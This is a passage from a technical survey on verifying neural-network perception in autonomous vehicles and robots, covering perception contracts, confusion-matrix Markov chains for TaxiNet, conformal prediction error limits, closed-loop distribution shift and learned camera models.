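Mitra's group makes a more modest case for measuring conformance, which is that a map of precision shows developers the states and conditions in which a network needs improvement and those in which operators should not rely on it. The landing study supports this, since it revealed the problem with glare, and most test landings in the excluded conditions failed. But low precision does not always mean that the network is poor. In the middle of the lane, the safety condition caused the low precision, and a developer who misread the map would try to fix LaneNet instead.

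Contracts can also reveal errors that a test drive could miss. In one example from Astorga and colleagues, LaneNet detected only two lanes on a three-lane road, so it placed the vehicle in the wrong lane. The resulting command met the safety condition at low speed but would not have at higher speed. A low-speed test that monitored only the vehicle's motion would have passed, but the contract rejects the estimate because it has to be safe at every permitted speed. This check requires the vehicle's true position, so testers need a simulator or a test site with extra sensors.

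*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models perception with probabilities instead of sets of allowed estimates. It separately tests whether a guarantee built from samples still holds in the deployment environment.

### From an estimate back to the actual state

A perception contract limits which estimates each actual state can produce, but a controller in operation needs the reverse, the set of actual states that could have produced the current estimate. If the contract for the simplified aircraft allows errors of up to 6 metres, an estimate of 3 metres could come from any actual offset between −3 and 9 metres. Miao and colleagues reverse a contract in this way to correct estimates during operation.

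*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) learns the reverse map directly from data. Its inverse perception contract is a small neural network that takes the vehicle's own state and the estimate, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value or are very large, since an ellipsoid covering the whole room would always contain the true value without being useful.

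They tested it on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad and switch off its motors inside a box measuring 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres. A camera located the pad using a printed marker, and a motion-capture system tracked the quadcopter. The two were not synchronised, which caused most of the error. If the ellipsoid was small enough to fit inside the box, the quadcopter landed at the corresponding position; otherwise, it moved closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, but only once when the same procedure treated the camera's estimate as almost exact.

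The experiment used a conventional marker detector, not a neural network, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would handle LaneNet. It does show how much a contract can depend on the conditions in which its data were collected. The ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements with the original camera settings. The rate rose to 11.05% with the same detector when the researchers increased the delay of the camera images.

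Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error rate that accounts for fitting the ellipsoids to the training data. One term in the limit grows with the square root of the number of network parameters divided by the number of samples. With roughly 11,000 parameters and 5,000 samples, this ratio is greater than one. Unless the other constants in the term are very small, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

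### Building the error limit into the controller

All the lane and landing studies start with a given controller and determine which errors it can tolerate. One can also start with a known limit on the error and design the controller to tolerate errors within that limit. Li et al. and Sun et al. both mention the measurement-robust barrier functions of Dean, Taylor and others as an example.

A control barrier function is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller may choose only commands that keep the function from falling too quickly as it approaches zero. A controller that has only an estimate of the state cannot calculate the function exactly, so the measurement-robust version adds a safety margin that grows with the possible error. This margin makes the command safe for every state consistent with the estimate.

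The taxiing example has a simple counterpart. Suppose the estimate y is never wrong by more than ε metres, and let u be the distance by which the controller moves the aircraft back towards the centreline. The actual offset can be anything from y − ε to y + ε, and the disturbance can add 1 metre in either direction. The aircraft is certain to stay within 8 metres if

y + ε − 7 ≤ u ≤ y − ε + 7.

If ε is at most 7 metres, moving back by the whole estimated offset, u = y, always satisfies this. The original controller, which moves back by half the estimated offset, tolerates errors of only 6 metres, so redesigning it raises the limit by a metre. No controller that uses only the current estimate can tolerate errors above 7 metres, because an estimate of zero could then come from an aircraft more than 7 metres to the left or to the right, and no single command is safe for both.

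Knowing the limit also lets the controller steer more gently. If ε is 2 metres, the controller does not have to steer while the estimate is between −5 and 5 metres.

A controller that relies on a false error limit can be more dangerous than one designed without it. Suppose the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline and the network outputs 5 metres, an error of 3 metres when the assumed limit is 2. A controller that steers only when the limit requires it does not steer, and a disturbance of 1 metre pushes the aircraft to 9 metres, off the taxiway. The original controller would have moved the aircraft back by 2.5 metres, leaving it at 6.5 metres after the same disturbance.

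## What can be proved if perception errors are treated as probabilities?

Real networks sometimes violate their perception contracts, and the safety proofs do not cover what happens then. An alternative is to measure how often the network makes each kind of error and calculate the probability that these errors will cause an accident. This does not prove that an accident is impossible.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

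A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each actual class receives each label. Developers routinely use one to evaluate a classifier. In their closed-loop study of TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues use confusion matrices in place of the camera and the network. They divide offset and heading into bands, run the network on the 11,108 labelled images, and count the results. For heading, the counts are:

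| Actual heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Let C(s, y) be the number of images with actual state s for which the network outputs y. Dividing each count by its row total gives the estimated probability of output y in state s:

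α(s, y) = C(s, y) / Σ_y′ C(s, y′)

When the aircraft is heading straight, for example, the network is correct with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. When the aircraft is heading right, the probability is only 0.516, and about 11% of the estimates are "left".

The accuracy of the offset estimates also depends strongly on the state. An appendix to the assumption-generation study gives the probabilities for three bands, with the centre band extending 2.7 metres to either side of the centreline. In the left band, the network outputs "centre" with probability 0.681 and "left" with probability 0.319. In the right band, it outputs "centre" with probability 0.398. In the centre band, it is correct with probability 0.962, perhaps because most of its training images showed an aircraft following the centreline. An overall accuracy figure would hide these differences. Geng and Waite (2025) use the same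 dependence to obtain tighter error bounds in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*.

The next step is to combine α with the controller g and the dynamics f. If the network outputs y, the aircraft moves from s to f(s, g(y)). The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore the sum over all estimates that lead there:

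P(s, s′) = Σ_y α(s, y) · [f(s, g(y)) = s′]

The bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Its size depends on the number of bands, not on the number of network parameters.

Suppose the aircraft is in the left band, heading left, so it must turn right. Since the model treats errors in offset and heading as independent, the network outputs "centre, straight" with probability 0.681 × 0.043 ≈ 0.029. The controller then goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Every other estimate that occurs in the data makes the controller turn right, so the aircraft straightens out with probability 0.971.

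In the right band, heading right, the same calculation gives a failure probability of 0.257. From the centre, heading straight, the controller wrongly turns right with probability 0.294, which takes the aircraft to exactly that state. It wrongly turns left with probability 0.045. The probability of failure within two movements is therefore

0.294 × 0.257 + 0.045 × 0.029 ≈ 0.077.

Nearly all of this comes from the right-hand side, because the network's errors on the left rarely change the command.

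### The closed-loop TaxiNet study

For the closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the offset into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and kept three bands for the heading. The network classified the offset correctly for 62.39% of the images and the heading correctly for 69.99%. It almost never put an image on the wrong side of the taxiway. It placed four of the 2,693 images from the inner-left band on the right, and four of the 3,304 from the inner-right band on the left.

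The probabilistic model checker PRISM computes the chain's probability of reaching an error state without simulating individual runs. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline, heading straight, it calculated the probability of violating each of the two safety properties. Each query took less than about a tenth of a second, even for a model of 30 steps.

Multiplying the published probabilities for the first three movements in the five-band model gives about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7% chance of exceeding the heading limit. The three-band model, built for the same network from the same number of images, gives about a 13% chance of leaving the taxiway in three movements. In that model, two wrong turns or missed corrections can take the aircraft from the centre over the edge, compared with three in the five-band model. PRISM's answer is exact for a given model, but the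 two figures for leaving the taxiway differ by a factor of more than ten, so neither is a reliable estimate for the real aircraft.

Positions within the same band can also differ in how likely they are to be misperceived. An aircraft 2.8 metres left of the centreline appears to be in the centre band if the estimate is off by little more than 0.1 metres. At 7.9 metres, the error would have to exceed 5 metres. The three-band model uses the probability 0.681 for both positions. That probability is wrong if the aircraft spends more time near the edge of the taxiway than it does in the data set's images.

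Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, criticise earlier models for ignoring this problem. They study a detector with a yes-or-no output and use logistic regression to estimate how its behaviour changes within each discrete state. Their model then gives each probability as a range, which also allows for the limited number of images. They prove that, with high probability, these ranges are wide enough to make the calculated chance of safety a lower bound on the true one. In tests on a simulated braking system, including one with the object detector YOLO11, their models were conservative, unlike simpler ones.

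### Designing the rest of the system around the errors

Once engineers know how often a network errs, they can choose a controller to suit it. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeepDECS. The engineer first models the system as if perception were perfect, leaving the controller's choices open. DeepDECS then adds the network's error probabilities and searches for controllers that meet the requirements with the best available trade-offs between goals such as safety and speed.

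In the main example, a robot travels between waypoints while another agent moves nearby. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to proceed or wait and look again. The probability of a collision-free journey must be at least 0.9. The other agent is nearby 80% of the time, and on a collision course in a quarter of those cases, so a robot that never waits has an 80% chance of avoiding a collision. On 49,000 test samples, the network missed 9% of the collision courses and raised a false alarm in 22% of the safe cases. With these rates, a robot that waits after every alarm avoids a collision about 97% of the time, if each new look is independent of the last.

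Waiting after every false alarm wastes time. DeepDECS therefore splits the confusion matrix according to whether the network passes a check, such as having a confidence of at least 0.8. When the network was confident, it raised a false alarm in about 5% of safe cases, compared with 50% when it was not. A controller can use this difference to wait less often after a low-confidence alarm. Calinescu and colleagues prove that additional checks never make the best available controllers worse. They also prove that if no controller meets a requirement with perfect perception, none will meet it with the real network. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method by computing a new controller during operation when the network and its measured uncertainty change.

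Developers can also use the matrices to see which errors matter. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that the connection between a classifier's metrics and the requirements on the whole system is poorly understood. They build a Markov chain from the classification errors and calculate the probability that the system meets a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

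The calculation also works in reverse. In her talk slides, Păsăreanu suggests leaving the error probabilities as unknowns and deriving them by analysing the closed loop. Suppose the aircraft in the three-band model must have at most a 1% chance of failure in its first two movements. If the rest of the matrix stays the same, the failure probability in the right band, heading right, can be at most (0.01 − 0.0013) / 0.294 ≈ 0.03. The network must then produce a safe command for at least about 97% of images from that state, up from 74%. Developers could also meet the requirement by reducing unnecessary right turns from the centre, so the requirement does not set a unique target for each state.

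For continuous motion, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models the perception errors as random quantities instead of modelling the network's outputs. It derives a sufficient condition for the closed loop to be mean-square stable, a form of stability that concerns the average squared deviation.

### One model for each condition

A single matrix averages over every condition in the data set. Watson and colleagues separated bright TaxiNet images from dark ones and found that the network estimated the heading band correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre and heading straight, the network output "centre, left" for 621 dark images and the correct estimate for only 499. In the 2023 model, that error makes the controller turn right unnecessarily.

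Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate Markov chain for each condition. A scenario is one condition lasting for a fixed number of steps H. If P is the chain's matrix of transition probabilities, Pᴴ gives the transition probabilities over the whole scenario. From Pᴴ they extract a summary (A, b). For each starting state s, A(s, s′) is the probability of ending in s′ without a failure, and b(s) is the probability of a failure during the scenario.

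Two consecutive scenarios have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The second part means that the system fails either in the first scenario or in the second after surviving the first. Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took about 80 seconds, and combining them in any order then took very little time. A direct PRISM calculation for 64 consecutive bright scenarios took about 482 seconds.

For the TaxiNet experiments, the table shows the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or exceeds the heading limit during two scenarios of 20 steps each. Each figure is the worst case over all starting distributions in which the aircraft has at least a 0.9 probability of being in the centre and heading straight.

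| Lighting | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random at every step | 30.7% |

The single-matrix approach, shown in the last row, greatly overstates the risk in good light and understates it in the dark. The order of light and dark also matters, probably because an aircraft that starts badly can recover in the light before it gets dark.

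Developers may not know the order of conditions in advance. To cover every order, Watson and colleagues look for a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states that every scenario preserves. Suppose that whenever φ holds at the start, each scenario fails with probability at most ε, and φ holds again at the end if there was no failure. Then any sequence of k scenarios fails with probability at most

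1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In a small example, a scenario that starts in state 1 ends in state 1 with probability 0.6, ends in state 2 with probability 0.2, and fails with probability 0.2. From state 2, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Let φ be the condition that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The starting distribution most likely to fail under φ gives state 1 probability 0.7 and state 2 probability 0.3, so the failure probability is at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The paper that this example comes from gives a limit of 0.15, which is too low. Among runs that survive, neither state's probability exceeds 0.7, so φ holds again. The rule therefore limits the failure probability over two scenarios to 1 − (1 − 0.17)² ≈ 0.311. The exact value from the worst starting distribution is 0.301.

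For TaxiNet in bright light, the rule works with ε = 0.01, so ten scenarios have at most a 9.6% chance of failure if the starting condition holds. When bright and dark scenarios can come in any order, ε rises to 0.306, and the upper bound on the chance of failure is 84% for just five scenarios. The rule is sound, but its bound depends on how well the network performs in the worst condition.

The other case study is a simulated F1Tenth car, a model racing car that navigates with a laser sensor. The scenarios are left turns, right turns and straight sections of track, each with a limit of 30 steps. The car fails if it hits the edge or runs out of time. When the car started from a nearly ideal position, its worst-case failure probability was 6.9% for four right turns and 33.8% for four left turns. It was 51.4% for a right turn, two straights and a left turn, so the number of left turns alone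 doesn't predict the risk. The state in which the car enters each section also matters.

The rule gives a failure probability of zero over any number of straight sections, given a suitable start. For right turns and straights in any order, ε is 0.13, which limits the failure probability over four sections to 43%. Including left turns raises ε to 0.74. These results also assume that the controller always knows which type of section the car is on. Watson and colleagues say that the high error probabilities from both case studies "should be taken with a grain of salt" because the models are so simplified.

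### Errors that persist from frame to frame

All these Markov chains draw a new estimate at every step, using only the current state and, in some cases, the current condition. But a camera on a moving aircraft takes successive images under almost the same light, with many of the same shadows and tyre marks. If one of these causes a wrong estimate, the next estimate is likely to be wrong too.

Assuming that perception errors are independent over time can make the calculated risk too low or too high. Suppose that 10% of estimates are wrong and that an accident requires two wrong estimates in a row. The probability that both estimates in a given pair are wrong is 1% if errors are independent, but 10% if the estimates in each run are either all correct or all wrong. If one wrong estimate is enough to cause an accident, the probability of an accident over 20 steps is 88% with independent errors,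 but still only 10% if each run is all correct or all wrong.

The scenarios of Watson and colleagues address part of this problem, because darkness persists for 20 steps instead of being drawn afresh for each image. This seems to have little effect on the average risk. The overall heading accuracy of 70% implies that about 57% of the images are dark. If each 40-step run were entirely dark or entirely bright in that proportion, the average failure probability would be at most 0.57 × 55.1% + 0.43 × 3.0% ≈ 33%, close to the 30.7% for lighting chosen at every step. Most of the risk falls on the flights in the dark, though, which the average doesn't show.

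Within each scenario, errors are still independent from step to step, because Watson and colleagues explicitly assume that the current condition and discrete state alone determine the probabilities of the estimates. A patch of glare that affects ten successive images therefore violates the assumption unless it has its own scenario. They leave gradual changes in conditions to future work. Cleaveland and colleagues widen the probabilities for each state, but their perception model also depends only on the current state and on noise.

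The independence assumption is especially doubtful when a system responds to a bad image by taking another. In one version of the closed-loop TaxiNet model, a runtime monitor rejects 17.9% of images, and the system aborts after ten rejections in a row. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun caused the first rejection, it could easily cause the next nine.

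*The missing link* (2021) develops a safety case for perception in automated driving that addresses sequences of errors. A car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle can miscalculate that vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it. Because the perception component works on single frames, the safety case needs a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of error patterns in individual frames. The expression can differ between conditions. If 1% of frames are wrong, the probability that five particular frames in a row are all wrong is 1 in 10 billion if errors are independent, but it could be as high as 1% if errors always occur together. Engineers need evidence about the dependence between frames to justify any figure below 1%.

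Evidence of dependence between frames has to come from continuous recordings. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* starts from complete runs, each with the actual and estimated states at every step, so its data contain this dependence. A Markov chain can represent some of it if the probabilities also depend on the previous estimate. The three-band taxiing model has nine actual states and nine estimates, so the full table would then need 81 rows instead of nine, and the probabilities for all of them would have to be calculated from the same number of images.

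## How much can a finite set of test images guarantee?

Researchers estimate both the conformance rate of a perception contract and the probabilities in a confusion matrix by counting errors on a finite set of images. Another set would give different counts. A guarantee has to cover images outside the set and allow for the possibility that the set happened to be easy.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to calculate an upper limit for the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use for autonomous systems. Suppose a team measures the network's error on K calibration images, which played no part in training. The team chooses a failure rate δ and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The limit is the error in position

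p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next error is within this limit with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is larger than K, the limit is infinite, because there are too few images to guarantee anything at that failure rate.

With 999 calibration images and a failure rate of 1%, p is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the limit is the 990th smallest error. If the new error and the 999 calibration errors come independently from the same source, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the limit only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 1%.

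If the 990th smallest of the simplified taxiing network's 999 calibration errors were 5 metres, the next estimate would meet the 6-metre requirement with probability at least 99%. The nine larger errors could be of any size. The argument requires only that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. It doesn't depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

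The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the true success rate varies randomly from one set to another. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its distribution, which in this example has a mean of 99% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. For about one calibration set in twenty, new errors exceed the limit more than 1.6% of the time. A team with only one set can allow for an unlucky set by choosing a higher limit. If it uses the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th, it can be at least 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%.

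### From one image to a whole run

A failure rate of 1% per image guarantees nothing about whether a run of 100 steps will be free of failures. The usual way to combine the steps is the union bound, under which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, here 100%. The probability can actually be that high. If every run contains exactly one failure, at a random step, then each step has a failure rate of only 1% but no run is free of failures.

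For 99% confidence over the whole run, the union bound requires a failure rate of 0.01% per step. The error limit is then finite only with at least 9,999 calibration samples, and with exactly 9,999 it equals the largest error among them. The 11,108 TaxiNet images would be just enough if they were independent samples from the right source. If images late in a run differ systematically from early ones, each step needs its own 9,999 samples.

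The alternative is to treat a whole run as one sample and record only its largest error. With 999 calibration runs, the error at every step of a new run stays at or below the 990th smallest of these values, with probability at least 99%. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this approach and notes that errors within a run do not have to be independent. A patch of glare that spoils ten successive images therefore doesn't invalidate the limit, although it was a problem for the Markov chains. The minimum number of calibration runs for 99% confidence falls to 99.

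The limit is usually higher than for a single image because it must cover the worst moment of a run. It applies only to runs of the same length. The team also needs to know the actual state throughout every calibration run, which requires a simulator or extra sensors.

If the limit for the simplified aircraft is 6 metres or less, the earlier algebra shows that a new run stays on the taxiway with probability at least 99%. The team could have reached the same conclusion without analysing perception. In at least 990 of the calibration runs, the errors were within the limit, so by the same algebra the aircraft stayed within 8 metres of the centreline. Applying conformal prediction directly to the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline would therefore also give a probability of at least 99%.

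Analysing perception separately does not strengthen this guarantee for a finished system that has already completed hundreds of representative runs. It does show which errors the system can tolerate, and it might let the team reuse the perception data after changing the controller, but only if the limit still holds with the new controller.

### Error limits that depend on the state

Error limits from conformal prediction can also vary with the state, like the stepped limit that Hsieh used for the drones. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) divide the states into regions and calculate a limit for each. The sample for a region is a run's largest error in that region. If a whole run may exceed its limits with probability α, each of the M regions gets a failure rate of α/M. The union bound then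 adds failure probabilities over a few regions instead of a hundred steps.

Next, reachability analysis computes the set of states that the system could reach at each step if the errors stay within their limits, as in the landing proof. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

Waite and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from an image, while the controller received the true velocity. They simulated 4,000 runs, set half aside for testing, and chose an overall confidence of 95% over 90 steps. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, prioritizing low limits in frequently visited states and early in the run, because early uncertainty grows as the analysis proceeds. They used the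 other 1,500 to set the limits. With seven regions, each is allowed a failure rate of about 0.71%, so if every run visits a region, its limit is the 1,491st smallest error.

The track is 1.8 units long, and the table gives the width of the largest reachable set:

| Error limits | Largest reachable set | Average computing time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One limit for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 |
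| Limits that vary with time | 0.225 | 1,044 |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 | 9,745 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 |

With one limit for all states, the analysis could not rule out positions across more than half the track. Optimised regions gave the most precise result but took about five times as long to analyse as limits that vary with time, because the analysis has to split a reachable set that overlaps several regions into separate cases.

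The researchers trained the network on images with varying contrast but added blur in the 4,000 runs. The blur made the network much less accurate in some places, but the limits were still valid because the calibration images were blurred too. The guarantee requires the calibration images, but not the training images, to be like those in operation.

Geng and Waite extended the method by allowing some regions a higher failure rate than others. On a model racing car with a laser sensor, the benefit was small. The total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the best limits that vary with time. The verified distance from the walls was about 21 centimetres instead of 20, and verification took 212.5 hours. In some of their mountain-car tests, 94.7% of the 2,000 test runs stayed within the limits, slightly below the 95% target. This is consistent with the theory,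 because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets and the test set is a random sample.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

The Markov chains built from confusion matrices need a similar allowance for limited data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* replaces each estimated probability with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a conservative confidence interval for a proportion. For example, TaxiNet correctly classified 1,017 of 1,972 images with a rightward heading, which gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 54%. It classified none of the 2,101 images with a leftward heading as rightward, so the estimated probability of that error is zero, but the interval extends to about 0.18%.

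The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each probability can take any value in its interval. It also allows several next states where the discrete model cannot determine which one follows. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of safety that the model permits. If this is 1 − β, the guarantee has two levels:

Pr_data [ Pr_run (the run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

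The inner probability concerns what happens during a run, and the outer one concerns the data used to build the model. More data can narrow the intervals but cannot remove the risk from the network's actual errors.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. Its estimates of the waypoint's position contained random noise. With α set to 5%, the model gave a lower bound of 69% on the probability of success from the most distant start. The agent always succeeded in simulations under the same conditions, so the bound was very cautious. The bound was also sensitive to how finely the researchers divided the space. In a separate comparison, it was 3.6% with squares 1 unit wide and 69.5% with squares 0.75 units wide.

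For a mountain car with a camera, the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal was 99.91%, but in the reported starting states the car was already well up the final slope and at or near its maximum speed.

The outer confidence level is also weaker than it appears, because the published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within each state but not among the states. The waypoint experiment had 576 states, and 95% confidence in each one does not give 95% confidence in all of them together. Dividing α among the states as well would fix this, but it would widen the intervals and lower the guaranteed probability of safety.

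The intervals also do not account for errors that persist from one image to the next. The method is designed for data from complete runs, but the researchers built these models by placing the agent or car in each state and collecting 100 or 200 estimates there.

### When the controller changes the images

All these guarantees require new images to come from the same source as the calibration images. In a closed loop, that source depends on the controller, which influences where the vehicle goes. TaxiNet's offset estimates, for example, are far less accurate on the left of the taxiway than in the centre. An error limit based on runs close to the centreline may therefore fail if a new controller lets the aircraft drift.

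A team can cause this problem by acting on its own error limit. Suppose calibration runs with the original taxiing controller give a limit of 2 metres. As the earlier calculation showed, a controller designed for that limit does not have to steer while the estimate is within 5 metres of the centreline. With this controller, the aircraft will spend more time far from the centreline, where errors may exceed 2 metres. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this "closed-loop distribution shift". *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a related effect, in which other road users or robots react to the new controller and change the data further.

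*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can make a safe system unsafe. Its example has the same circularity, although the errors are in a model of the motion rather than in perception. A quantity x must not become negative. In the model, a positive command increases x, but in reality it decreases x. The calibration runs use a constant negative command, so x always increases and every run is safe. Conformal prediction then gives a valid limit on the model's error. A new controller uses this limit as a safety margin and issues a positive command when x is close to zero, which pushes x below zero.

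Their remedy is to change the controller gradually and collect new calibration runs after each change. Before each change, they calculate how much it could increase the error and add that amount to the limit. This preserves the guarantee from one controller to the next, but it requires a known bound on how much the error can change with the controller. For a camera, that would mean knowing how quickly the network's error can grow as the vehicle reaches unfamiliar positions. Repeating the calibration until the limit settles avoids this calculation. But according to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the theory for that approach shows convergence only under an extra mathematical condition and does not guarantee that the limit holds after every update.

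Dixit and colleagues remove the dependence on the controller altogether by treating a whole environment, such as a furnished room, as one sample and recording the worst error from any position in it. The recorded error therefore does not depend on which positions the controller visits.

They applied this to a four-legged robot that had to cross a room without hitting chairs. A pre-trained network drew a box around each chair, and the calibration determined how much to enlarge the boxes so that they covered the chairs completely. For a safety rate of 85%, the boxes had to be enlarged by 0.73 metres. Averaging over positions instead of taking the worst one reduced this to 0.02 metres. Boxes enlarged by 0.73 metres could easily block a route, so the robot combined views from different positions and treated a place as free once any view showed it to be free.

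The researchers tested the robot on 30 arrangements of chairs in a real 8-by-8-metre room. It avoided collisions in 90% of trials, but with the averaged calibration it hit a chair in half the trials. The guarantee assumes that the obstacles do not move and that new rooms come from the same source as the calibration rooms. The researchers also checked a fixed sample of positions, because checking all of them was infeasible.

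The same idea applies to the missing premise in the taxiing proof, that the error is at most 6 metres for every offset and all permitted conditions. A team could sample 999 combinations of taxiway, weather and light, and measure the worst error across all offsets for each. If the 990th smallest result were at most 6 metres, the premise would hold in a new combination with probability at least 99%. The team could then switch to any other controller that tolerates errors of 6 metres, and would not need to collect new images. This reuse makes analysing perception separately worthwhile. Conditions that change during a run would need further treatment.

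Many methods still rely on calibration runs that resemble those in operation. Waite and colleagues leave data from a different controller to future work. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which controls simulated robots from images, calibrates its error limits on the same expert demonstrations used to train its models, arguing that they resemble the situations that arise during planning. Even if they do, a model tends to make smaller errors on its training data than on new data. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, note that a guarantee for single images would carry over to the loop easily only if the calibration images matched those the loop produces.

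### When the surroundings change

Distribution shift can also come from outside the system. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives changes in traffic density and visibility as examples and warns that safety guarantees from the original conditions may no longer hold.

If the team knows how the conditions have changed, it can give some calibration samples more weight. Suppose 20% of the calibration images are dark, but half of the images in operation will be. Each dark calibration image then counts 2.5 times and each bright one 0.625 times. This works if the proportions are right and the images are otherwise similar. Reweighting cannot help with snow if no calibration image shows snow. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that in practice teams have to estimate the weights, which can weaken the guarantee.

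A team can instead raise the limit enough to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the original. The team does not need to know the new distribution, but someone has to justify the distance.

Adaptive methods adjust the limit during operation, raising it after an error exceeds it and lowering it when errors are small. They can keep the long-run failure rate close to a target under almost any shift, but the failures may all occur in the few minutes when the vehicle is in danger. These methods also require a way to measure each error. A system that predicts where a pedestrian will be can check its prediction a moment later, but an aircraft that relies on a camera for its position may have nothing to compare the estimate with.

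*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* instead checks whether the old model fits the new environment. The researchers collect new runs there. For each state, they use Bayesian statistics to calculate how likely the true error probabilities are to lie within the model's intervals. They report the median of these values as the confidence in the model. Wider intervals increase this confidence but reduce the guaranteed probability of safety.

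For the simulated agent, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four tests in the original environment and zero in ten shifted ones. But the shifts were severe, and even in the mildest, the agent's success rate fell from 100% to about 50%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not say conclusively whether the model still applied, so the experiment does not show how well the check detects a moderate change.

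The median also does not measure what the theorem requires, which is the probability that the model fits in every state at once. A median of 0.7 means that half the states have a confidence of 0.7 or less. The researchers prefer the median because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result, but a vehicle can crash in a state that it rarely visits. The check also requires the actual state at every step of the new runs, so a team has to operate the vehicle in the new environment, with extra sensors, before it can find out whether the guarantee applies there.

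## Can the camera be modelled so that the network is verified directly?

Perception contracts, confusion matrices and calibrated error limits all rely on sampled images. Another approach is to model the camera as a function g that takes the actual state x and a few extra numbers z, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, and returns an image. The network N then produces the estimate N(g(x, z)). This combined function has only a few inputs, however many pixels the image has, so a verification tool can try to bound its output over whole ranges of x and z.

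For the simplified aircraft, the missing premise becomes

|N(g(x, z)) − x| ≤ 6 for every x from −8 to 8 and every z in the allowed range.

The network N and the camera model g are both explicit formulas, so a tool can try to prove the error limit. Engineers can also skip that limit, add the controller and the aircraft's dynamics to the model, and check directly that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. The network then needs no specification of its own, but someone has to supply g.

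### A learned image generator for TaxiNet

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues learn g from data. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and its heading up to 30 degrees off the runway's direction. They reduced each image to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, the input size of a small version of TaxiNet.

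They then trained a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a state and two random numbers into an image. The random numbers allow images of the same state to vary, for example in how much of a centreline dash is visible. The discriminator classifies images as real or generated, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

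This generator contained layers that most verification tools cannot handle, so the researchers trained a simpler one, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy its images. They also tried training the simple generator directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to produce only views from between the dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out much of what the camera sees.

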